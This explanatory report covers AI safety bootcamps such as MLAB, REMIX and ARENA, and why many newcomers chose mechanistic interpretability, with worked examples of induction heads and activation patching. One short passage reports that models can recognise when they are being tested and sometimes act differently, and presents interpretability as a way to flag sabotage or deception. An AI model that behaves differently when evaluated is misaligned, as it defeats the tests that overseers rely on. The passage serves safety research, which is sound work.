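# AI safety engineering bootcamps and why so many newcomers chose mechanistic interpretability

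## What are these bootcamps, and what is mechanistic interpretability?

AI safety engineering bootcamps are full-time courses of a few weeks in which people learn, mainly by writing code, the skills for technical research on making AI systems safe. A prominent one is ARENA, the Alignment Research Engineer Accelerator, which runs in London and publishes its exercises online for free. Like MLAB, an earlier course, it prioritizes exercises over reading. In the report on its second run, ARENA said such courses were needed because universities lagged far behind current practice. Participants said their undergraduate courses had not taught them about the transformer, the design behind today's language models.

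These courses have covered several subjects since 2022, but many of their students went on to mechanistic interpretability. Researchers in this field use a neural network's internal numbers to work out how it produces its outputs. Rob Wiblin of 80,000 Hours, a career advice organisation, said the field had grown from perhaps a handful of people to potentially hundreds in about five years.

People disagree about why so many newcomers chose mechanistic interpretability. Some think it was the easiest area to enter, because beginners found ready-made exercises and could get a result on cheap hardware. Others think newcomers compared the options and judged this work important. These explanations could both be partly true, but the difference matters to anyone who runs a course. If newcomers chose it for convenience, good exercises on another subject should redirect them, whereas new exercises would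 change little if they chose it for its importance.

### How a language model completes a sentence

A neural network is a long calculation with adjustable numbers called weights, or parameters. Training changes these numbers slightly, many times, until the outputs improve. A transformer language model learns in this way to predict the next piece of a text. For example, GPT-2 Small, an early OpenAI model that beginners often study, might have to continue the fragment *The cat sat on the*.

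The software first cuts the text into tokens, which are words or parts of words from a fixed vocabulary. This fragment has five. A model of this size has 124 million weights, a vocabulary of 50,257 tokens, and 768 numbers to represent each token, according to course slides from San Diego State University. *Transformer Internals*, an online tutorial, explains that the 768 numbers come from a lookup table, so *cat* starts with the same list wherever it appears. The model then adds a second list that depends only on position, because later steps would otherwise have no direct record of word order.

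The five lists pass through twelve layers. Each layer contains twelve attention heads, which move information between tokens, and a further block of arithmetic that reworks each token's list separately. For every token, a head computes a set of shares over that token and the ones before it, and the shares add up to one. To invent some figures, a head might assign the final *the* a share of 0.6 for *sat*, 0.3 for *on*, 0.1 for *cat* and next to nothing for the rest. It extracts a short list of numbers, v, from each of those tokens and mixes the lists in proportion:

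mixture at *the* = 0.6 × v(*sat*) + 0.3 × v(*on*) + 0.1 × v(*cat*)

The head then converts this mixture back to 768 numbers and adds them to the list at *the*. To set each token's share, the head multiplies the list at *the* by one table of weights to form a "query", and the list at each available token by another table to form a "key". The better a key matches the query, the larger that token's share. A mask blocks all later tokens so that the model learns to predict the next word without access to it, according to a teaching guide from Tufts University.

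After the twelfth layer, the model turns the list at the last token into a score for every entry in the vocabulary, then converts the scores into probabilities. *Mat* or *floor* might be among the most probable. The program picks a token, appends it to the text and runs the calculation again.

Activations are the numbers the model computes while processing a particular input. Weights stay the same for every input once training ends, and the lookup table alone holds about 38.6 million of them. Replacing *cat* with *dog* changes the activations. For the five tokens here, the model's 144 heads compute a total of 2,160 attention shares, and anyone who has the model on a computer can print them all. In an online collection of *Exercises*, the student runs this fragment through GPT-2 Small and finds the token that the last *the* draws on most in a single head.

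### What interpretability researchers look at

Neel Nanda, who runs the mechanistic interpretability team at Google DeepMind, told 80,000 Hours that researchers can see every parameter and activation in a model but do not know what they mean. The algorithm inside a language model comes from training rather than from a programmer. Nanda compares the field to biology, which studies organisms that did not evolve to be understandable to people.

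His short definition of the field is using a model's internals to understand it. Bereska and Gavves (2024) set a more demanding standard in their review, *Mechanistic Interpretability for AI Safety*. They say the field aims to specify a network's computation completely, if possible in a form as explicit as pseudocode (an informal outline of a program), and to identify what causes what inside the network. They distinguish this from methods that study only inputs and outputs, methods that measure how much each part of the input influenced the answer, and methods that search a network's internal representations for human concepts.

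The choice of definition affects what counts as interpretability work. A probe, for instance, is a simple statistical model that predicts from a network's activations whether they contain some piece of information, such as that a user's request is harmful. Bereska and Gavves place probes among the concept-based methods, and Nanda notes that they are much older than mechanistic interpretability, though he has become enthusiastic about them. ARENA teaches probes in its interpretability week, so the broader definition suits the courses better, and a count of newcomers under the stricter one would be smaller.

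ARENA also teaches evaluations and reinforcement learning. An evaluation, or eval, is a test of what an AI system can do or tends to do, based on its behaviour. Reinforcement learning, or RL, is a way of training a system by rewarding the results of its actions.

Given the cat fragment, an interpretability researcher would ask which heads carried information from *cat* and *sat* to the final *the*, and whether overwriting those heads' activations changes the prediction. An evaluator would feed the model several hundred unfinished sentences and score the endings, without examining the model's internals. Someone working on reinforcement learning would have the model write endings, assign each a reward, and adjust the weights to make high-reward endings more likely. The reward may come from a second model that has learned human preferences (RLHF, reinforcement learning from human feedback) or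 from an automatic check of the answer (RLVR, reinforcement learning from verifiable rewards). A sentence about a cat has no checkable answer, so RLVR suits problems in mathematics or programming better.

In safety work, an evaluator may want to know whether a model can help with a cyberattack, or whether it behaves worse when it works as an agent, taking many steps with software tools. Evaluation and mechanistic interpretability overlap in practice, since an evaluator can read a model's activations during a test.

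Some researchers think a model's internals matter for safety because its behaviour can mislead. Nanda told 80,000 Hours that models can often recognise when someone is testing them and sometimes act differently as a result. He hopes interpretability tools can detect this and, with little computation, flag signs of sabotage or deception while a model is in use. Bereska and Gavves likewise say that a causal understanding of neural networks can help check that AI systems' values agree with human ones.

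### Five weeks at ARENA

The eighth run of the course, ARENA 8.0, took place from 25 May to 26 June 2026 at the London Initiative for Safe AI, an office that several AI safety organisations and training programmes share. ARENA gave each subject one working week:

| Dates in 2026 | Subject | Main content |
|---|---|---|
| 25–29 May (optional) | Neural network fundamentals | PyTorch, a Python library for building networks; how training adjusts weights |
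| 1–5 June | Transformers and mechanistic interpretability | Building and sampling from a transformer; finding the parts that carry out a task; probes |
| 8–12 June | Reinforcement learning | Classical methods in simple simulated environments; RLHF and RLVR on language models |
| 15–19 June | Evaluations | Working out what harm to test for; writing test questions; building and testing agents |
| 22–26 June | Capstone project | A short research project of the student's own choosing, alongside careers advice |

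A normal day opened with a lecture. Students then worked through exercises in pairs and asked a teaching assistant for help on Slack when they got stuck. At the end of the day they filled in a two-minute form, and an algorithm used their answers to assign partners. At least two guest speakers a week came from organisations such as Google DeepMind, Apollo Research and the UK AI Security Institute.

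Participants spent most of their time on exercises. A participant in an earlier run, who wrote *How to work through the ARENA program on your own* (2025), estimated that pairs programmed together for six to seven hours a day and doubted that everyone could keep that up alone. In a pair, the participant explained, taking turns makes it easier to concentrate, and one partner often knows how to continue when the other doesn't. Each exercise isolates a small idea and comes with a worked solution and ratings of its difficulty and importance. In *How ARENA course material gets made*, one of the course's main writers describes first reproducing a published result, then noting which ideas each piece of code required, and then trying to build exercises that test one of those ideas at a time.

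The exercises also include automatic tests that show students what their code should do. ARENA used to advise against AI coding assistants, arguing that people learn the key calculations by writing them out. *New ARENA material*, an announcement from early 2026, instead recommends that more students use language models to move faster, while still doing by hand the exercises that seem worth it.

The interpretability week has by far the most material. The 2025 participant counted nine days of it, most of them longer than days elsewhere in the course, while the other weeks each had roughly a week's worth. Students do the core exercises and then choose among the remaining topics. Even so, some ARENA 8.0 participants reported finishing only about half of what the course intended for the week. A student who liked the subject would have had plenty left to study.

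For the capstone, ARENA encourages students to reproduce the results of a research paper and, if they can, extend them. The example in its call for applicants was an interpretability project, in which a student would take a method the course teaches for tracing one behaviour through a language model and apply it to another behaviour. A single example is weak evidence that ARENA pushed students towards interpretability, but it would have shown applicants what a typical project looked like.

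Other courses depart from this pattern. *Experience Report ML4Good AI Safety Bootcamp* describes a camp that ran from nine in the morning to nine at night on most days, with lectures and discussions on governance and career planning as well as technical subjects. *Lessons from organizing a technical AI safety bootcamp* describes a remote course that about half the participants attended part-time. The full-time students worked through all of ARENA's material, so ARENA's choice of subjects reaches people who never go to London. ARENA has announced a ninth run, from 5 October to 6 November 2026, with broadly the same structure as before.

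### Who gets a place

ARENA 8.0 drew 571 applications, up from about 370 for the previous run, which ARENA had called its most competitive to date. Applicants filled in a form, took a coding test and had an interview. ARENA's report gives the number of offers as both 30 and 35, but 35 fits the other figures, since eight of the 35 could not attend and 27 people began. Those 27 were fewer than one in twenty applicants, and 26 of them finished.

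The organisers looked for Python skills and signs that applicants would go into AI safety rather than general AI development. They advertised in narrow channels, such as the 80,000 Hours job board, to reach people who already knew something about the field. ARENA covered travel, housing and food but paid no stipend, so participants also had to be able to go five weeks without pay.

ARENA acknowledges that it is "not a true entry-level AI safety programme". Twelve of the 26 finishers held doctorates or were working towards them. Eight came from AI safety jobs or fellowships, and six had secured full-time posts in the field before the course began. Some of them hardly count as newcomers, if a newcomer is someone who has not yet held a research post in AI safety.

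This group does not represent everyone who enters the field. People who prefer policy or pure theory have little reason to take a Python test, and those who try the free exercises at home and give up never appear in ARENA's figures. Applicants may have applied partly because they already knew and liked the exercises, which would skew the group towards the subjects the exercises are known for. ARENA also prefers applicants to have a solid idea of how they might best contribute to technical AI safety and how the course would help, so a student who leaves for an interpretability project may well have chosen the subject before the course began.

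## How did interpretability come to be taught in the first bootcamps?

Interpretability entered the bootcamps through Redwood Research, a nonprofit in Berkeley, California, that began working on technical AI safety in 2021. Late that year, shortly before its first course, Redwood split its research between two teams. One kept trying to train a language model never to produce a certain kind of harmful text, and the other began working on interpretability.

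Buck Shlegeris, one of Redwood's leaders, explains why Redwood chose interpretability in *The inaugural Redwood Research podcast*, a conversation with Greenblatt published in January 2026. He says the AI company Anthropic had shared unpublished work on how transformers compute their outputs, and the direction looked promising. Paul Christiano, a safety researcher whom Redwood often consulted, thought the plan reasonable. Shlegeris, who would lead the work, also believed it suited him because he was good at mathematics and at inventing concepts. He now regrets giving his own talents so much weight in the decision.

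### MLAB

Redwood ran its first Machine Learning for Alignment Bootcamp, or MLAB, in January 2022 with Lightcone Infrastructure, which runs the discussion site LessWrong. (Alignment is the part of AI safety concerned with making AI systems pursue the goals people intend.) *Apply to the ML for Alignment Bootcamp (MLAB) in Berkeley* (Habryka and Shlegeris, 2021) advertised about 20 places on the three-week course, and 28 people eventually took part. Buck Shlegeris designed the curriculum with Ned Ruggeri, a co-founder of the programming school App Academy. Shlegeris, who had studied there at 19, remembered students programming for hours at a stretch because somebody nearby could help whenever they got stuck, and he wanted to recreate that for machine learning.

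He thought students should implement small things in a carefully planned order, rather than read papers or try to reproduce whole ones, because they would get feedback much sooner and so learn much faster. In one exercise, students wrote an image-recognition network called ResNet from scratch and then loaded the weights of a trained copy into it. If the network then failed to recognise pictures, they knew at once that their code had a mistake, whereas someone reproducing an entire paper may work for days before finding one.

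Shlegeris gave a rough timetable of the first run in *Apply to the second ML for Alignment Bootcamp (MLAB 2) in Berkeley*. The timetable had fifteen main topics over three weeks, plus optional days and an optional fourth week for projects. Students began with array programming and ResNet, then built two language models, BERT and GPT-2, and learned to split training across several processors. Three topics were on interpretability, one each on ResNet, GPT-2 and transformers more generally. Two were on reinforcement learning, first the standard algorithms and then their use on language models. Each topic probably took about a day, since there were five topics and five compulsory days a week.

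When Redwood surveyed the participants, some were surprised that the main course contained so little about alignment. Shlegeris replied that alignment research on machine learning systems takes basically the same skills as understanding those systems, so people might as well study the systems first and apply the knowledge later. He made a partial exception for interpretability. He thought that emphasising it throughout was a good way to teach how the systems work, and that this understanding would be useful in several kinds of research. This reasoning supports teaching interpretability even to people who will never work on it, and even if another branch of safety research were more urgent.

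Redwood planned about 40 places for the second run, in August 2022. Shlegeris expected it to include more systematic material on transformer interpretability, because Redwood had spent much of the time since January researching the subject itself and now had "a bunch more opinions". Some of the same people did the research and the teaching. Ryan Greenblatt, for example, came to Redwood to write MLAB exercises and work as a teaching assistant, and later moved to its interpretability research.

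Redwood also recruited through the course. After the first run it hired three participants and three teaching assistants, although about two thirds of the participants were students who could not yet take a job. Shlegeris says Redwood valued three outcomes about equally: good safety research at Redwood, good safety research elsewhere, and other useful work by people who understood machine learning. MLAB also trained people who worked outside interpretability, including Beth Barnes, who founded the evaluation organisation METR.

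### REMIX

Redwood Research's next programme, the Redwood Mechanistic Interpretability Experiment (REMIX), was devoted entirely to interpretability and ran for a month in the winter of 2022–23. *Apply to the Redwood Research Mechanistic Interpretability Experiment (REMIX)* (Nadeau, Xander123 and colleagues, 2022) describes a plan for 30 to 50 participants, whom Redwood would pay and house. Applicants needed basic Python and linear algebra but no experience of interpretability. Redwood particularly wanted people who had done experiments in another science, such as biology or economics. Anyone unfamiliar with transformers would first work through preparatory material and build one.

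Redwood wanted the participants to produce more work like *Interpretability in the Wild* (2022), a study of how GPT-2 Small handles one kind of sentence. For example, given "Bob and Alice went to the shop, and Alice gave a drink to", the model predicts *Bob*. The researchers looked for the circuit behind this behaviour, a set of connected parts that together carry out an identifiable step. Shlegeris had urged them to find the biggest circuit anyone had found. They found a large one that explained the behaviour much better than a simpler account, but it failed the hardest of their own tests. When they removed the attention heads that seemed mainly responsible, the model still did the task almost as well, because other heads changed their behaviour to compensate.

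Redwood came to think that dozens of beginners could do interpretability research at once because of a method called causal scrubbing. Until then, nobody had a clear standard for judging a proposed explanation, and Redwood expected a large group to produce unreliable results. With causal scrubbing, a researcher first writes down which parts of the model matter for a behaviour and what information each part uses. A program then swaps activations between inputs wherever the explanation implies that the swap should make no difference. For example, if the explanation is that a certain attention head uses only the position of the repeated name, the program can replace that head's activations with ones from a sentence that has different names in the same positions. If the model's predictions get worse, the explanation is wrong or incomplete. If they don't, the explanation has passed a test, though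 the method can't prove it correct.

The first week followed the MLAB format, with pair programming and set exercises:

| Day | Exercise |
|---|---|
| Monday | Use Redwood's software to read and change what happens inside a network |
| Tuesday | Reproduce results on induction heads, which find an earlier occurrence of the current token and copy what followed it |
| Wednesday | Test explanations of induction heads with causal scrubbing |
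| Thursday | Reproduce results on a small model that judges whether brackets are balanced |
| Friday | Reproduce part of the study of *Bob* and *Alice* sentences |

Redwood had recently worked on all of these subjects, and some of the results were still unpublished when it advertised the programme. After the first week, participants formed small groups and tried to explain further behaviours, mostly in GPT-2 Small. They did not need a research plan because Redwood's staff would direct the work by default.

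Redwood said in the call that it was running REMIX to find out whether its findings about GPT-2 Small applied to other tasks and models, and that each new investigation might turn up a surprise. It might hire participants who did well, and it expected the rest to take useful skills elsewhere. It also wanted practice at running a large research collaboration, in case alignment work ever required one. Shlegeris thought the research would probably repay the money spent, but he admitted that developing people and gaining experience had influenced the decision. Redwood also described interpretability in the call as one of the most promising directions for preventing an AI takeover, although Shlegeris warned that it had picked behaviours that were unusually easy to explain.

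REMIX produced some research. *Towards Automated Circuit Discovery for Mechanistic Interpretability* (2023) presents a way to automate part of the search for circuits. According to its acknowledgements, REMIX's support made the work possible, and Oliver Hayman built an earlier prototype during the programme. Another group, using REMIX materials and Redwood's software, found that causal scrubbing can pass a false explanation if the swaps improve some predictions and worsen others, leaving the average unchanged. Both are useful contributions to method, but Redwood had mainly hoped for a large number of new explanations of what models do.

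Anonymous critics of Redwood wrote in 2023 that many REMIX projects had too little mentorship, and that the organisation had expanded before it was confident in its research agenda. Redwood's chief executive, Nate Thomas, replied that he shared many of their concerns but disagreed with parts of their critique. He thought Redwood's research output was too low, largely because of how it had organised and managed its staff. His reply was about Redwood as a whole, so it doesn't show how well REMIX went.

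By then Redwood's leaders had also begun to doubt the subject. Shlegeris remembers walking around the empty classroom during a week's break in the middle of REMIX, in about December 2022, and asking himself whether mechanistic interpretability was worth so much effort. His team had applied causal scrubbing to explanations published over the years, and the scores were much worse than he expected. Greenblatt remembers being pessimistic even before REMIX started, which is hard to reconcile with the enthusiasm of the October call. Both men were speaking years later and may have the order of events slightly wrong. They now think Redwood should probably not have done interpretability research at all. Shlegeris does, however, think that MLAB went well overall.

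In the first half of 2023, Redwood Research moved on to problems where access to a model's internals might beat simpler methods, whether or not anyone could explain what the internals were doing. It lists no plans for a third MLAB and offers the curriculum on request. Other people were already teaching from it.

### ARENA

Callum McDougall, who founded ARENA, was a student in the second run of MLAB. He says he quit his job and began working on alignment full-time afterward. The first ARENA had only five full-time participants and borrowed heavily from MLAB and a deep learning curriculum by the researcher Jacob Hilton. ARENA 2.0 drew on both again, and on feedback from the first group. It ran in London from 22 May to 30 June 2023, in offices it shared with SERI MATS, a programme that pairs new safety researchers with mentors.

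Its six weeks had four taught chapters, after which students had about six days for capstone projects:

| Chapter of ARENA 2.0 | Days | Main content |
|---|---|---|
| Prerequisites | 5 | Neural networks, training and optimisation |
| Transformers and mechanistic interpretability | 8 | Building a transformer, then a sample of interpretability research |
| Reinforcement learning | 7 | Basic theory, standard algorithms and RLHF |
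| Training at scale | 4 | Graphics processors and ways to divide training among them |

The timetables don't show that interpretability crowded out the rest of the course between 2022 and 2023. ARENA's interpretability chapter took a third of its 24 taught days, while interpretability made up three of MLAB's fifteen topics. But ARENA's chapter included building a transformer, whereas MLAB treated building and fine-tuning language models as separate topics. Counting those topics would bring MLAB's total to six in fifteen, slightly more than ARENA's share.

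The material had become much more specific. MLAB's timetable listed a look at "various interpretability techniques on GPT-2". ARENA had exercises on induction heads, on superposition (a network's ability to represent more features than it has separate numbers for) and on TransformerLens, a free Python library for reading and changing a model's activations. ARENA based much of the chapter on material Neel Nanda had already released. Redwood's researchers had described the *Bob* and *Alice* circuit in November 2022, and REMIX had turned it into a Friday exercise that winter. By the following summer, beginners at ARENA in London could spend two days on it as an optional project.

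Reinforcement learning had nearly as many days but less developed material. While recruiting students, ARENA advertised for people to help design the chapters on reinforcement learning and training at scale. In the end-of-course survey, participants rated how well structured each chapter's material was, and the median scores out of ten were 9 for interpretability, 6 for reinforcement learning and 5 for training at scale. Students who had come to learn about RLHF wanted to build more of it from first principles, because the libraries hid details they needed to understand. ARENA thought the lower scores were largely due to testing those chapters on fewer people. The group was small, with at most sixteen people answering the survey's career questions, but the difference between 9 and 6 fits the way ARENA had assembled the chapters.

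### Courses that reused the exercises

MLAB's material was not public at first, so readers of the 2022 call who wanted to study alone could not use it. ARENA put its exercises online. By September 2023 the website had received more than 2,800 visitors, and a Slack group for people studying remotely had over 300 members. Nanda used the exercises to train a group at SERI MATS, where six of the 15 participants ranked them among their three most helpful resources. People planning an interpretability programme in Southeast Asia contacted ARENA, as did several organisers in Europe.

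Other courses had copied MLAB directly. *Apply to the Cambridge ML for Alignment Bootcamp (CaMLAB)* offered a two-week version to people with no machine learning experience, and gave interpretability and reinforcement learning as example topics. Rio P published a day-by-day plan for another two-week version in Oxford, with places for about ten students. They would spend the first week building networks, including a GPT model. The plan for the second week was three days on interpretability, including one on models trained for algorithmic tasks, followed by two on reinforcement learning.

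ML4Good, which began in France, also took inspiration from MLAB but wanted to spend more time on concepts. One version of its curriculum has a week of classes followed by a week of group projects. Two of the seven days of classes cover interpretability at least partly, and one covers reinforcement learning. ML4Good later asked ARENA for permission to use parts of ARENA's material.

| Course | Length of main timetable | Interpretability | Reinforcement learning |
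|---|---|---|---|
| MLAB, Berkeley, January 2022 | 15 topics | 3 | 2 |
| MLAB, Oxford version | 10 days | 3 | 2 |
| ML4Good, week of classes | 7 days | 2, one shared with optimisation | 1 |
| ARENA 2.0, London, 2023 | 24 days | 8, including building a transformer | 7 |

Each of these courses gave more time to interpretability than to reinforcement learning, though sometimes only a little more, and neither subject filled half of the timetable. At ARENA, the difference in teaching hours was too small to explain by itself why so many more students went on to interpretability. The content also differed. Chapters on interpretability introduced students to a series of recent research results and the tools to extend them, while much of the time on reinforcement learning went to general methods that people outside AI safety also use.

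Later courses kept this emphasis. Alignment Research Bootcamp Oxford, a two-week course in the summer of 2025, was for people new to mechanistic interpretability. Its students would build GPT-2 Small, learn interpretability techniques, reproduce research papers and do some work on RLHF. The remote Finnish Alignment Engineering Bootcamp took its exercises and its balance of subjects from ARENA.

These organisers could teach interpretability without having to judge for themselves whether it was the most important topic. Redwood had made that judgment in late 2021. Its leaders were changing their minds a year later, but by then the exercises existed and students liked them. Someone starting a course in a new city could adopt a tested week of interpretability exercises far more easily than write a week on another branch of safety research.

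ARENA wrote in its report on the 2023 course that interpretability had taken up a very large share of the time given to particular approaches to alignment, and that the course could be much more balanced. It wanted to write exercises on attacks against models, evaluations, and scalable oversight (supervising AI systems on work that people cannot easily check). But it decided to leave these topics out of the third run, except as papers that students could choose to reproduce. It worried that good teaching material on them might help people build more capable AI, and it wanted more help from experts first. Interpretability researchers had already given ARENA software and worked examples. ARENA did not add a chapter on evaluations until 2024.

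## What does a beginner do in an interpretability exercise, and why is it easy to start?

Two exercises recur in the material from Redwood, Neel Nanda and ARENA. In one, the student finds the attention heads that let a model continue repeated text. In the other, the student traces how GPT-2 Small finishes sentences like the one about Bob and Alice. ARENA was still teaching both in January 2026. Each exercise requires a small public model and a few dozen lines of Python, and the student can check the result against a published answer.

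### Finding an induction head

The *Transformer Lens Main Demo Notebook*, a tour of the TransformerLens library in runnable code, illustrates induction heads with a news article about Michael Jordan. Many surnames can follow *Michael*, but if the full name has already appeared in the article, *Jordan* is a very good guess. An induction head finds the earlier *Michael* and retrieves the token that came after it.

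A model might also predict *Jordan* because the name was common in its training text. To rule this out, the student uses a text that no model could have met in training, made of 50 random tokens followed by the same 50 again. The student then measures the model's prediction error, or loss, at each token:

loss = −ln(probability the model gave to the token that came next)

A probability of 1 gives a loss of zero, and smaller probabilities give larger losses. Because the formula uses natural logarithms, the unit is the nat. In the first half of the text, the next token is equally likely to be any of the 50,257 in GPT-2's vocabulary, so a model can do no better on average than to give each a probability of 1/50,257:

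−ln(1/50,257) = ln(50,257) ≈ 10.8 nats

Uneven guesses lower the loss on some tokens but raise it more on others. Suppose the vocabulary had only two tokens, both equally likely. Equal guesses would always give a loss of 0.69 nats. Guesses of 0.9 and 0.1 would give a loss of 0.11 when the favored token came up and 2.30 when it didn't, for an average of 1.20. The same holds for 50,257 tokens, so 10.8 is a floor for the average loss in the first half. A model trained on ordinary text will usually do worse, since it gives common words a higher probability than they have here.

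The first token of the second copy is just as unpredictable, because nothing in the text marks the point where the repetition starts. After that, a model that can copy should get almost everything right. If it gives each correct token a probability of 0.9, say, its loss falls to 0.11. When TransformerLens plots GPT-2 Small's loss, averaged over ten such texts, it drops steeply at the halfway point. (The floor depends on how the student picks the tokens. arena-in-12-weeks' *Opening the box*, a study-group page that follows ARENA, draws them from the whole vocabulary. The TransformerLens notebook draws them from a range of 9,000, which lowers the floor to about 9.1.)

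The drop shows that the model can copy, but it doesn't show which part does the copying. To find that part, the student counts positions. Suppose *lamp* is the tenth token and *river* the eleventh. *Lamp* appears again at position 60, and to predict *river* a head has to draw on position 11, 49 places back. The distance is the same throughout the second half, because the second copy starts 50 places after the first and the useful token is always one place after the earlier match.

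For each of the model's 144 heads, the student measures the share of attention that goes to the token 49 places back, averaged over the second half of the text. A head that spread its attention evenly over everything so far would score around 0.01, while a perfect induction head would score 1. In GPT-2 Small, head 5 in layer 5 scores extremely high. (Programmers count from zero, so this is the sixth head in the sixth layer.) The notebook then repeats the test with a text of 20 random tokens, where the useful token is 19 places back. This would expose a head that passed the first test only because it always attends to the token 49 places back, whatever the text.

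The induction head depends on a previous-token head in an earlier layer, which copies information about each token into the list of numbers for the token after it. The list at *river* therefore contains some information about *lamp*. When the model processes the second *lamp*, the induction head's query matches the key at *river*, and the head copies *river* forward. The mechanism needs at least two layers because the induction head uses the previous-token head's output.

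Wang reports in *Find the induction heads in GPT-2* that the exercise took about eight hours, most of them spent on ARENA's material. Having a published answer to compare with helps, but it can be falsely reassuring. Patel tried to reproduce the same finding in about 300 lines of code and wrote in the project's description that it had recovered all five of GPT-2 Small's published induction heads. Two hours later, Patel noticed that the scoring formula was off by one place.

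The student also can't tell from a high score whether the head affects the prediction. To test that, the student sets the head's contribution to zero and measures the loss again. In a TransformerLens example, doing this to a first-layer head raises the loss on an ordinary English sentence from 4.00 to 5.45, so the model typically gives the right token less than a quarter of its former probability.

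Later research suggests that induction is more complex than beginners learn. *The Dual-Route Model of Induction* describes two sets of heads in Llama-2-7b, a much larger model. One set copies tokens, and the other copies the meanings of words. Removing the token-copying heads ruins the model's ability to copy nonsense, but removing either set alone hardly affects its copying of English words. An exercise with random tokens therefore reveals only the token-copying heads. Saanum (2025) found that some induction heads also use the tokens before an earlier occurrence of the current token to select the match most useful for prediction.

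### Following a name through GPT-2 Small

The second exercise uses unfinished sentences such as *Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to*. The correct next word is *Mary*, the person who receives the drink, so researchers call the task indirect object identification, or IOI. On a very similar sentence, GPT-2 Small gives *Mary* a 70% probability and *John* less than 5%. In TransformerLens' *Exploratory Analysis Demo*, students work through a quick, deliberately unrigorous version of the analysis in *Interpretability in the Wild*.

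The student first needs one number for how well the model does. A logit is the model's score for a vocabulary entry, before conversion to a probability. For this sentence,

logit difference = logit(*Mary*) − logit(*John*)

Each extra point makes *Mary* about 2.7 times as probable relative to *John*. Anything that raises both names' scores equally cancels out, so the student can ignore how the model determines that the next word should be a name rather than *the* or *them*.

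GPT-2 Small's built-in bias toward *John* over *Mary* doesn't cancel. It is about 1.3 points, which alone would make *John* 3.7 times as probable. To offset this, the notebook uses eight prompts in four pairs, where the two prompts in a pair differ only in who does the giving. On average across all eight, the right name scores 3.55 points higher than the wrong one, which makes it about 35 times as probable.

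To find where in the model the necessary information is, the student uses activation patching, which means replacing an activation from one run with that from another to see whether it causes a behaviour. There are four steps:

1. Run the original, "clean" prompt and save the activations.
2. Run a "corrupted" prompt in which *Mary* replaces the second *John*. The right answer is now *John*, so the logit difference, which is still *Mary* minus *John*, becomes negative.
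3. Run the corrupted prompt again, but overwrite one activation with the saved clean one and let the model finish the calculation.
4. Measure how far the logit difference has moved back towards its clean value.

The patching score expresses this movement as a fraction:

score = (patched − corrupted) / (clean − corrupted)

Suppose the logit difference is 3 in the clean run, −3 in the corrupted run and −1.5 after patching. The score is then (−1.5 + 3) / (3 + 3) = 0.25. A score of 0 means that the patch did not change the logit difference, and a score of 1 means that it fully restored the clean value. Scores below 0 or above 1 are also possible.

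In the notebook, the student patches the list of numbers for one token at the start of one layer, then repeats this for all twelve layers and all fifteen tokens, or 180 combinations. At the start of the first layer, only patching the second name makes a difference, because it is the only word that differs between the prompts. The useful result is that attention heads in layers 7 and 8 move the information from the second name to the last word, *to*, where the model makes its prediction.

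The notebook also estimates what each head adds directly to the logit difference. Two heads in layer 9 push strongly towards the right name. One head in layer 10 and another in layer 11 push strongly towards the wrong one, and Nanda wrote in the notebook that he wasn't sure why. The full published circuit has 26 heads in seven groups. Together, they find the names in the sentence, detect which one occurs twice and favour the other.

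A score of 0.6 would be causal evidence, which attention shares alone can't provide. The student changed only one activation, and the output moved 60% of the way to the clean result, so the activation must contain information that differs between the two prompts and that later parts of the model use.

Scores don't have to add up to 1, because the same information can pass through several places in turn, and patching any of them could restore the answer. We therefore can't conclude that the activation is responsible for 60% of the result. We also can't tell from the score what the activation's numbers mean or how one part connects to the next. A part with a low score may still matter, because if the model needs two heads at once, restoring only one may have no effect.

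The choice of prompts also limits the conclusion. Both prompts mention two people and end with *gave a drink to*, so patching between them can't detect what makes the model expect a name. Nanda advises students to try several kinds of corrupted prompt and to work out beforehand what they could learn from each.

### What TransformerLens does

With TransformerLens, the whole patching operation takes a few lines. Slightly simplified, they look like this:

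```
clean_logits, saved = model.run_with_cache(clean_prompt)

def replace(activation, hook):
    activation[:, position] = saved[hook.name][:, position]
    return activation

patched_logits = model.run_with_hooks(
    corrupted_prompt, fwd_hooks=[(place, replace)])
```

The first line runs the clean prompt and caches the activations, storing each under a name. The function `replace` is a hook, which means the program calls it when it reaches a certain point in a calculation. It takes an activation from the second run and replaces one token's numbers with the saved ones. The last command runs the corrupted prompt and applies `replace` at `place`, which could be the start of layer 7. TransformerLens has a hook point at every activation.

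Nanda wrote the library after he left Anthropic's interpretability team and began independent research. He had found good free software for training and running language models but very little for studying their internals. Anthropic's own researchers used a private tool called Garcon, which Nelson Elhage and Chris Olah had built, and Nanda based his library's core features on it. According to TransformerLens' *Getting Started*, the library was first called EasyTransformer. *Interpretability in the Wild* used that early version.

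Without such a library, a student could still do both exercises but had to write more code. Reading the attention shares was fairly easy, because the standard PyTorch version of GPT-2, from the company Hugging Face, could return them on request. Changing them was harder, because PyTorch's own hooks apply to the input or output of a whole layer, whereas attention shares are computed partway through one. The student would usually edit a copy of the model's source code, then check that the edited model still gave the same outputs as the original. GPT-2's code also stores the query, key and value weights for all heads in one table, so the student had to work out which numbers belonged to which head. The student might have to repeat most of this work for a different kind of model.

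TransformerLens puts more than 40 models into a common form, so a student can load another one by changing its name. The notebook loads DistilGPT-2, a shortened GPT-2, this way and reruns the induction test with the same code. But supporting so many models makes the library's code hard to read, so Nanda sends students to a simpler implementation to learn how a transformer works.

Some earlier exercises needed no such software. In a set that Anthropic published through Transformer Circuits, its interpretability site, the student writes the individual weights of an attention head so that the head carries out a chosen algorithm. This tests whether the student understands the mechanism but involves no experiment on a trained model.

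### The cost of starting in 2022 and 2023

GPT-2 Small's 124 million weights take up about half a gigabyte at four bytes each. Google Colab, a website for running Python notebooks, gave people free use of a graphics processor with many times that much memory. Nanda's *Concrete Steps to Get Started in Transformer Mechanistic Interpretability*, a guide from late 2022, says that a free notebook could handle models up to GPT-2 Medium, which is almost three times as large. It warns that training a language model would take serious computing power.

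RLHF involves training, and a standard training program stores about four numbers for every weight: the weight itself, the direction in which to change it and two running averages. For GPT-2 Small that takes about two gigabytes, which fits within the 16 gigabytes of the T4 processors common on Colab. But GPT-2 Small is poor at following instructions, so a student who wanted to study RLHF on something closer to a chatbot might have chosen a model with seven billion weights. Training all of them would take about 112 gigabytes, before counting the second model that supplies the rewards. Methods that train only a small number of extra weights need much less memory, and they became popular during 2023.

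Interpretability was not the cheapest option in terms of hardware, though. Theoretical alignment work needed no graphics processor, and neither did a simple evaluation, since a student could send questions to a company's model over the internet for a small fee. Dangerous-capability evaluations were harder to enter because they were most useful on the newest and strongest models, and companies controlled access to those before release. Testing an older, weaker model such as GPT-2 Small would teach a student little about cyberattacks.

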